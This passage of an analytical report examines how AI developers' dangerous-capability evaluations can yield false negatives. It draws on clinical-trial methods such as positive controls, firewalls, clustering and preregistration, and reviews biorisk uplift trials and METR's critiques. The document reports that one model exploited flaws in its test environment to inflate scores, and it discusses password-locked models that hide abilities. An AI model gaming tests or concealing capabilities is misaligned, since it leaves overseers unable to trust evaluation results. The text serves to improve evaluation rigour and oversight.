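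The definition of a threshold can also favour a negative result. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that nobody can ethically test whether a model could help develop and deploy a real biological weapon from start to finish. Evaluators test parts of the process instead. They need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't if a single step is missing or uncertain.

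### When a high score is welcome

Developers also gain from advertising capability, and the skills that help a customer find software flaws can help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade with gains in coding and long knowledge-work tasks. It also reassures readers that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A company in this position wants high scores on tests whose results its customers read and low scores on tests that trigger restrictions.

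Some developers add safeguards before they have confirmed that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it was unsure whether they were required. In 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but still introduced protections against that threat. These precautions make a false negative less dangerous, but Anthropic took them at its own discretion, and a company under more commercial pressure could decide differently.

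Many developers can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in biology. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Three months earlier, AI companies were saying that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in the field and clearly exceeded human experts.

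A developer could still argue that building a weapon takes hands-on skill that a model cannot pass on. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge this argument with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They warn that safety assessments that rely on the argument may create a false sense of security.

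Once a developer has conceded that its models cross one threshold and has put the safeguards in place, its interest in a negative result shifts to the next threshold. Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people who have basic training produce known weapons. Crossing its threshold for novel weapons would mainly require extending the existing protections to more uses. Crossing the threshold for automated research would require much more new work, so the company probably benefits more from a negative result on that threshold.

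### How well developers' reports support their conclusions

In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticised reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main complaint was that the companies seldom explained why their results showed a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology evaluations. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of the threshold but did not say what result would have put them over it. Google DeepMind reported results on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores.

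AI Lab Watch also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic replied that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. AI Lab Watch admits that it cherry-picked its examples, because public information does not allow a systematic check. The examples therefore show that leading developers had large shortfalls, but not how often.

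METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines one negative conclusion in detail. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer available was a less than 50% chance, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the odds were nearly even.

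Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, so any second thoughts were likely to lower the estimate. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

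METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and dropped that objection from an updated review, but it kept its objections to the survey.

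*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reaches a similar verdict on a later model. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. In a test of RNA design, Anthropic limited the model to a million tokens, about $50 worth, and the reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

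Both 2026 reviews accept Anthropic's conclusion, so they are not evidence that the tests missed a dangerous model, but they do suggest that the same methods might have missed one. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers state which results would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. This would answer AI Lab Watch's main complaint, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test.

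### Assay sensitivity

Drug companies also run studies in which they hope to find no important difference, as in a non-inferiority trial, or no side effect, as in a safety study. This incentive can lead them to conceal data. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. But a study can also miss a difference without anyone being dishonest, because its methods were too poor to detect one.

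ICH deals with this second problem in its guideline E10, on the choice of control groups. *Assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Trials of antidepressants often lack it, because many patients improve on placebo and mood scales are imprecise. If a new antidepressant and an established one give similar results, both may have worked, or the trial may have been unable to show that either did.

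A third group of patients on placebo can show whether the trial was able to detect an effect. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect an effect of that size and the new drug probably lacks one. If neither beats placebo, the trial has failed and provides little evidence about the new drug. Where a placebo would be unethical, the sponsor has to argue from earlier trials that the established drug reliably shows an effect under the same conditions, and that the new trial was run equally well.

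The *thorough QT study* applies this idea to safety. The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically with each beat. A drug that lengthens it can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Investigators compare the drug with placebo in healthy volunteers, often including a dose well above the normal one. Under ICH's guideline E14, the result is negative if the upper 95% confidence limit for the drug's largest average effect on the QT interval is below 10 milliseconds.

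Random noise widens the confidence interval, which makes a negative result harder for the sponsor to obtain. But a study could produce a false negative if it measured the heartbeat when little of the drug was in the blood. The investigators therefore include a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. If they can't detect its effect, they can't rely on a negative result for the new drug.

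The positive control has to have a small effect, because even a poor study would detect a drug that lengthened the QT interval by 50 milliseconds. ICH asks for an effect of about 5 milliseconds, close to the level that concerns regulators.

### A positive control for elicitation

For elicitation, the positive control can be METR's reference model or a password-locked model. Each has a known ability that the evaluators should be able to recover. A developer could also plant a fault, such as by disconnecting a tool from the scaffold, and see whether the evaluators find it.

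The thorough QT study suggests two conditions for a good control. The control's hidden ability should be only slightly above the threshold, since recovering an obvious one proves little. The evaluators should also not know which model they have or what score to expect, because a team that knows the expected score can work until it reaches that score and then stop.

Suppose an older model solves 30% of tasks with a plain prompt, and another team has spent months finding a configuration that solves 55%. The evaluators get a disguised copy of the model and pass if they solve at least 50% of 200 fresh tasks. Evaluators who find a 55% configuration will pass about 93% of the time, while those who get no further than 40% will almost never pass.

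Passing once is weak evidence about the next model. If the evaluators recover the ability in ten controls out of ten, their true recovery rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 5%. They could still be missing 26% of capable models. Suppose the developer believed before testing that a new model had a 30% chance of being above the threshold, and that the procedure never gives a false alarm. With a 26% miss rate, a negative result leaves a probability of

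(0.3 × 0.26) / (0.3 × 0.26 + 0.7) = 10%.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile above about 5%, so the developer should still add them. The figure would fall below that level only after 25 controls without a failure.

Even this calculation assumes that the new model resembles the controls. In a thorough QT study the resemblance is close, because the same investigators measure the same interval with the same equipment for both drugs. In elicitation, an ability can serve as a control only if somebody has already elicited it, and a new model may have abilities that need a technique nobody has tried. Failing a positive control is therefore more informative than passing one, because a failure means that the evaluators' negative results cannot be trusted, while a pass removes only one reason to doubt them.

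### The firewall around interim results

Adaptive trials also protect against a sponsor's hopes by keeping interim results from the sponsor. ICH warns that knowledge of these results can affect people's behaviour in ways that are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". For example, if word spreads that a drug is doing badly, doctors may recruit fewer patients and patients may stop taking it.

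The independent data monitoring committee therefore works behind a firewall. A statistical group with no other role in the trial prepares the unblinded results. The committee reviews them and sends its recommendation to a few designated people at the sponsor who are not on the trial team. These people usually don't see the results, though they may see key figures if the committee recommends stopping early. ICH expects a sponsor that wants more access to give a compelling reason in advance and to record who saw what.

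A recommendation can reveal the results. If the protocol gives a formula for calculating a new sample size from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that a wide range of effects leads to the same size. The sponsor can also put the exact rule in a confidential document instead of the protocol.

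Elicitors couldn't do their job behind a firewall like this. If a committee told them only that the model had scored 30% and that they should continue, they would not know whether the model had refused, run out of tokens, misread a tool's output or misunderstood the exploit. Each problem needs a different fix, and elicitors have to read the transcripts to find out which one occurred. A doctor in a trial can give the assigned treatment without knowing how other patients are doing, but an elicitor has to keep changing the method based on earlier results.

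Some of the reasons for a firewall don't apply to elicitation. There are no patients to drop out when the results look bad, and a model that starts each attempt afresh has no access to its earlier scores. But interim results could still bias the staff. If they know that the model has solved 19 of the 50 tasks and that one more success will put it at the threshold, they may be more inclined to let the next doubtful failure stand.

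A partial firewall could address this. Elicitors would see everything from the development set, and a separate group would run the test set. If that group found a fault, such as a crashed server, it could describe the fault to the elicitors without revealing the total score. The people who classify failures could also work from individual transcripts without knowing the running score.

### Separating elicitation, stopping and judgement

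A developer could go further and give three decisions to different people. The table sets out one possible arrangement.

| Group | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitors | All transcripts from the development set | Which configurations to try |
| Stopping group | Progress so far, money spent and ideas not yet tried | Whether the search has been thorough enough |
| Judges | Final results, test transcripts and positive controls | Whether the model has reached the threshold |

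The main benefit would be that an elicitor tired of the problem, or a manager with a release date, would no longer decide whether the search had gone far enough. The judges would also be less likely to defend a weak configuration, since they had no part in building it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out AISI's aim of defining in advance which results count as above a threshold. Doing so would further limit the judges' discretion.

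Separating the groups has drawbacks. The stopping group needs enough expertise to recognise a promising idea that nobody has tried, and people with that expertise are often the elicitors. Passing material between groups takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. If all three groups work for the developer, they also share its interest in the result. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts assess the risk and draft the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

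METR's one-way rule limits evaluators' discretion without creating separate groups. Their decisions to exclude or rerun attempts may raise the score but not significantly lower it. Anthropic's staff survey had the opposite bias, because its follow-up conversations were more likely to lower the apparent risk than to raise it.

The rule also needs limits. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks, and it solves 15. If the evaluators rerun all 35 failures and count any new successes, they can expect 10.5 more, for a total of 25.5, or 51%. Luck alone would put the model well above the threshold. METR therefore asks for a written summary of each run that counts as a failure, which the outside reviewer can check against the transcript. The reviewer could check in the same way that every rerun followed a real fault.

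The rule is harder to apply when a model cheats. When METR (2026) measured the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
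| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR's usual method gives the lowest figure, but the highest partly measures the model's skill at exploiting the test. Evaluators who always chose the highest score would report a number that METR considers far outside the range its tasks can measure. METR published all three figures and treated none as robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not above OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

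The one-way rule also doesn't help when evaluators never look for a better tool, because they have excluded nothing and rerun nothing, and the score stays low. METR proposes that a second team try to improve substantially on the result. The gap between 0.21 and 0.51 on RE-Bench suggests how much another team can sometimes raise a score. The second team needs the same model access and a serious budget, and the developer could pay it according to how far it raises the score. If it finds no improvement after a few days with a restricted version of the model, the original result is hardly any stronger. METR also suggests a slower check, in which evaluators predict how far later elicitation will raise the score and then compare the prediction with what happens.

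### What external evaluators can check

An outside evaluator has less to gain from a negative result, but usually needs the developer's permission to do the evaluation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and free tokens.

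Developers may also control what an evaluator can publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review of its February report. A veto makes favourable reviews less convincing, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones a company has stopped. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared.

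Anthropic's policy sets fairly strict conditions for external reviewers. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with companies like it. But the policy requires a full review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be above its automated-research threshold. A false negative would therefore also remove the requirement for an outsider to check that judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it did not do so for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic (2026) has separately proposed that the law should require developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results.

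The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already goes some way towards this for the companies that have signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires them to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer may skip the external testing only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it searched early and found nobody suitable, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The developer must show this partly through the new model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks, so weak elicitation could help it avoid the external test that might have exposed the weak elicitation.

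## What takes the place of patients as the unit of replication

An outside test is most useful when it is independent of the developer's own, and whether it is independent depends on what counts as one observation. In a clinical trial, each patient is one observation, but an elicitation campaign can produce thousands of results with nothing that clearly corresponds to a patient.

### What patients supply

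One patient's blood pressure rarely affects another's, so a trial of 200 patients provides nearly 200 independent observations. Random assignment creates a fair comparison group, and the differences between patients help investigators judge how much the result might vary among similar patients.

An adaptive trial needs one more thing from its patients, which is that new ones join at each stage. Take the blood-pressure trial that keeps one of two doses after the first stage. Let Z₁ be the first-stage test statistic, corrected for the choice between doses, and W the statistic from the second-stage patients alone. The final analysis can combine them as

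Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂W, where w₁² + w₂² = 1.

The protocol fixes the weights in advance. With two stages of equal size, each weight would be 1/√2.

If the drug does nothing, W follows the standard normal distribution whatever the committee saw in the first stage, because nobody had yet measured the new patients' responses. Z then follows the same distribution, so the usual cut-off keeps false positives at the planned rate. ICH gives fixed weights as an example of a method that lets the committee depart from its anticipated rule.

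### Five things evaluators can repeat

*Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements derived from AI models, defines a replicate as one instance of the randomness that researchers average over. Evaluators could average over at least five sources of randomness, and each lets them generalise to a different population.

| What evaluators repeat | What they can generalise to | What they leave untested |
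|---|---|---|
| Runs of one task | Further attempts at that task | Other tasks |
| Tasks | Similar tasks under the same configuration | Other configurations |
| Configurations | Typical configurations of the kind they built | The best configuration |
| Model checkpoints | Models from similar training | Models from different training |
| Elicitation teams | Searches by similar teams | Searches by better or very different teams |

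Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, matter least here because a release decision concerns one model. They would matter if a developer wanted its conclusion to apply to the next version too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with only a few independent models to treat the results as descriptions of those models. Checkpoints from a single training run are even weaker evidence about other models because they share most of their training.

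### A thousand runs of fifty tasks

Evaluators most often repeat runs, because an extra run takes little effort. In the invented cyber evaluation, they might run each of the 50 tasks 20 times and see 400 successes in 1,000 runs, or 40%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

But runs of the same task tend to agree, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond it. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always gets the same result on a given task. With m runs per task, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the effective number of results is

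1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.6) ≈ 81.

The standard error is therefore about 5.5 points. A single run of each task would have given 6.9 points, so the 950 extra runs reduced the standard error by only about a fifth. Further repetition would barely help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated queries about one item are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, so however often the 50 tasks are repeated, they are worth at most 83 independent runs.

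A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test for assistants that use tools, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and question difficulty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each, and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed every time or failed every time. The paper calculates that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, though it would probably help more at settings that make answers more random.

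### Which tasks the score is about

The right standard error also depends on which success rate is being estimated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes a model's success rate on a fixed benchmark from its success rate on the wider population of tasks. For the 1,000 runs above, the two estimates differ greatly in precision.

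| Question | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model solve these 50 tasks? | 1.0 points | 38% to 42% |
| How often would it solve new tasks of the same kind? | 5.5 points | 29% to 51% |
| Neither: all 1,000 runs treated as independent | 1.5 points | 37% to 43% |

Zhou, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Intervals computed as if all runs were independent were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

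An attacker will mostly face new targets, so the wide interval is usually the relevant one for safety. Even that interval is valid only if the 50 tasks resemble a random sample of the attacker's problems, and evaluators choose them by hand. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Published figures can be hard to interpret when the unit is unclear. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four of the prompts the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

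The simplest remedy for clustering is to average the 20 runs of each task and analyse the 50 averages. Their standard deviation divided by √50 is a *clustered standard error*, and it gives the 5.5 points directly, without a separate estimate of ρ. If several tasks involve attacking the same server, evaluators may need to treat the server as the cluster. It is easy to count runs instead of tasks by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the formula for independent runs, but later in the same paper they separate the variance between tasks from the variance within them, which shows why that formula fails for new tasks.

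### Adding scaffolds to the analysis

A *hierarchical model* handles clustering at several levels. It gives each task its own success probability, treats those probabilities as draws from a wider distribution, and estimates how much variation each level contributes. Researchers can add levels for scaffolds, benchmarks and AI models.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such models to about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. They scored from 0 to 1 how well an observed ranking would hold up under other conditions. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99. When they ranked the models alone, so that the order had to hold under other scaffolds, the scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered few scaffolds, often only two or three.

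Scaffolds do not always matter this much. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, changing the scaffold changed average scores by less than a point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27 points. Hacking probably depends more on the scaffold, since an agent without the right tool may be unable to attempt the task.

A hierarchical model can estimate the average score across scaffolds and how widely the scores vary, but it cannot show what an attacker's best scaffold would achieve if the sample contains no similar scaffold.

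### Fresh tasks at each stage

METR's elicitation guidelines allow evaluators to fix a fault and rerun the test tasks it affected. Reusing tasks is like running the second stage of a trial on the patients from the first. It breaks the combined statistic's assumption that W does not depend on chance results in the first stage.

Suppose the model attempts the same 50 tasks once in each of two rounds, and its true success rate across all tasks of this kind is exactly 40%, the threshold. If the 50 tasks happen to suit the model, Z₁ and W will both tend to be high. With ρ at 0.6, the correlation between them is also 0.6, so (Z₁ + W)/√2 has a variance of 1.6 instead of 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level will then wrongly place the model above the threshold nearly 10% of the time. A test designed to clear the model would wrongly clear it equally often. With fresh tasks in the second round, both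 rates return to 5%.

This calculation leaves out what the evaluators learn. After reading the first round's transcripts, they might tell the agent to search for forgotten configuration files, which helps on three of the 50 tasks but on few tasks outside the test set. The model gets better at the test set, but the gain overstates its ability on new targets, and no choice of weights can correct for this. Fixing what METR calls a spurious failure is much less of a problem, because the same fix would help on new targets.

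Evaluators could build 150 tasks and open 50 in each round, but new tasks are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

R* = √[(σ_w² / σ_b²) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)],

where σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task and σ_b² the variance between tasks. With ρ at 0.6, the first ratio is 0.4/0.6. If a new hacking task costs $2,000 to build and a run costs $10, roughly what AISI's long cyber runs cost, the best number is about 12. Repeated runs can therefore be good value, provided that evaluators do not treat them as new tasks.

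### Whether the replicate should be another team

Much of the elicitation shortfall comes from a team's early choices, such as which tools to connect. All its configurations may then share a weakness, just as all runs of a task share its difficulty. On this view, one team's whole campaign is a single observation, and the proper replicate is a search by another team that has not seen the first team's work.

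If teams are interchangeable and there are no ties, the chance that one more team would beat all k earlier teams is 1/(k + 1). That is 50% after one team, 20% after four and 5% after 19. If four teams have searched and ten equally capable attackers then try, the chance that at least one attacker does better than every team is 10/14, or 71%.

One objection is that a positive finding needs no second search, because one reproduced success establishes it. Teams also read the same papers and borrow the same scaffolds, so several may miss the same idea, and an attacker may be more skilled than any of them. Finally, four teams with a quarter of the budget each may all stop before finding what one team with the full budget would have found.

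These are good reasons not to take the formula literally. But when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, the main doubt is whether a different search would have found it, and more runs by the same team do little to resolve that. Two teams with different methods would therefore probably provide better evidence than five teams with similar ones.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions held in March 2025, which are the closest thing to a comparison of teams. Petrov and Volkov work with Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that entered its own agents. In the first competition, six teams entered seven agents and faced 20 challenges. Four agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14. One team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another had spent 17, and both agents solved 19.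 Palisade's two agents solved 19 and 14, so a single team covered the full range of results.

The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2, while the only other team's agent solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. All three agents shared this weakness, so testing three configurations did not protect Palisade from it.

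Neither competition was a controlled experiment, because the teams differed in both effort and design. A better study would give several teams the same model, budget and deadline, then compare their best results, but nobody appears to have published one. Teams may be hard to recruit. Petrov and Volkov invited 14 groups to the first competition and only two accepted, though others volunteered.

One network of governments has run joint tests, but these have provided little independent replication. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes one exercise, which had nine participants, including the European Commission. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests with a shared set of tasks and a simple scaffold. France and South Korea ran variations, and participants helped to translate tasks and check results. Adan, Wiaterek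 and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined all three of the network's published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. This was a reasonable division of work because the exercises aimed to improve testing methods.

Rerunning another group's test is a more limited check. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) repeated 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official records. On one benchmark, the official record contained empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. A rerun can expose faults like this, but if it follows the original protocol, it also keeps the original prompt, tools and elicitation shortfall.

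### A randomised trial with novices

Human uplift trials do have participants, and each one with access to a model has to work out how to get useful help from it. The trial therefore repeats this search many times, though usually with novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

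The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers preregistered the trial and finished the analysis plan before they knew the group assignments. The participants knew their own group, but two couriers mixed the samples so that the staff assessing them could not tell which group each came from.

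Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55%, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

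The trial was too small for the difficulty of its tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate, but it counts against a fivefold increase, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

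A smaller study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used computer-based and written tasks. One of its two groups had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. The other had ten people without such backgrounds, who answered questions over two months. Clustering matters here too, because the second group's many answers are evidence about only ten people.

### An average for the people and models in the trial

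A larger trial would give a more precise average, but the average can hide a large effect on the few people who matter most. If a model enabled one novice in 50 to complete the core tasks and made no difference to the rest, a group of 77 would have about 1.5 extra successes, too few to distinguish from chance. Among 1,000 people who wanted to cause harm and had the same access, 20 would gain the ability to complete those tasks.

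The trial's participants may also differ from the people who pose a threat. Most were undergraduates from the Boston area with four hours of training in using the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used one to help diagnose a failed experiment. METR's February 2026 article on the trial, by one of its researchers, notes that such a study measures the model's capability combined with the participants' skill in using it. The study may therefore understate what more practised users could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to acquire.

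The trial did not test one fixed model either. Participants could switch between models, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the final weeks. This makes it hard to say which model the result applies to. A drug trial would have a similar problem if the company changed its tablet near the end.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that this difficulty is common. They contacted 53 experts on uplift studies and interviewed 16, mostly from American universities and research institutes. The interviews covered 16 studies, including three that the experts did not expect to publish, with a median of 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges, including control groups that use AI anyway and users whose skill changes over time. They class only one as specific to language models, which is keeping the treatment the same when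 developers update their systems. Researchers can freeze the model version, but the results may then apply to a model that its developer has already replaced. Two of the biology trial's researchers also worked on the interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Timing makes this worse. METR's article notes that four new frontier models appeared while the biology trial was running, and that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It suggests running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether quicker benchmark tests predict real uplift. That schedule would work only where a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not suit a model with published weights.

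Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. The unit of replication would then be the model version, however many people took part in each trial. Two trials a year with one model each would produce ten data points in five years, which is few for a regression on several benchmarks. Testing more models per trial would help, and METR's article calls this straightforward because most of the biology trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed. But a separate estimate for each model would need a separate group of participants, and the biology trial was already too small with two groups.

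## Writing the adaptation plan in advance: protocols, registration and records

The researchers in the biology trial could finish their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. Evaluators looking for a better prompt or tool find it harder to plan ahead, because most of their useful changes respond to failures they have not yet seen.

### What a trial sponsor writes down

ICH expects the sponsor of an adaptive trial to send regulators a detailed file before the trial starts. The file explains why the sponsor chose an adaptive design, describes every aspect of the trial that may change, and gives the timing of the interim analyses and the anticipated rule for each decision. If the sample size may change, for example, the file includes the formula and the smallest and largest sizes allowed. It also covers the statistical analysis, who will see unblinded results, and the design's error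 rates, which sponsors often have to estimate by simulation.

After the trial, the sponsor resubmits the plan with a record of what happened, so regulators can compare the two. The record includes the actual number and timing of the interim analyses, whether the trial followed the planned rules, the reasons for any departure, and the monitoring committee's minutes.

Evaluators could copy most of this, but they could not list the adaptations in advance. The team may not know that the agent should save its notes before its context window fills up until they have watched it work, and writing "we may change the prompt" in the plan would rule nothing out.

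ICH is less strict about exploratory trials, which come earlier in a drug's development. General principles for adapting may be enough there. In a dose-escalation trial, for instance, investigators may weigh a statistical model's recommended dose against new information about side effects. ICH accepts this because one or more separate trials will usually follow to confirm the findings.

Working on a development set and then confirming the result on a test set is similar. But the confirmation removes only the selection error, and the elicitation shortfall remains.

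### What evaluators can fix and what they can only log

Evaluators can plan for some failures without knowing the remedy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments on AI models that includes an option for staged designs. A researcher might commit to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, or to using harder questions if it is above 90%.

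An elicitation protocol could contain similar rules for common problems. If more than 5% of development runs end at the token limit, the evaluators double the limit and repeat those runs. If the model refuses tasks, they fine-tune it to comply. For unforeseen failures, the protocol can at least require a minimum number of hours spent looking for a remedy.

The table divides the decisions accordingly.

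| Part of the evaluation | Fix before testing | Log during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Threshold, scoring method and the actor whose abilities the team is trying to match | Any task with faulty scoring |
| Data | Which tasks belong to which set | Who opened each set, and when |
| Search | Minimum effort and responses to common failures | Every prompt, tool and scaffold, with the reason for trying it and its effect |
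| Repairs | What counts as a spurious failure, and how many reruns it allows | Each fault, its repair and the score before and after |
| Stopping | Who decides, and what the team must have done first | Ideas the team did not try |
| Reporting | Draft conclusions and a publication date | Every departure from the plan |

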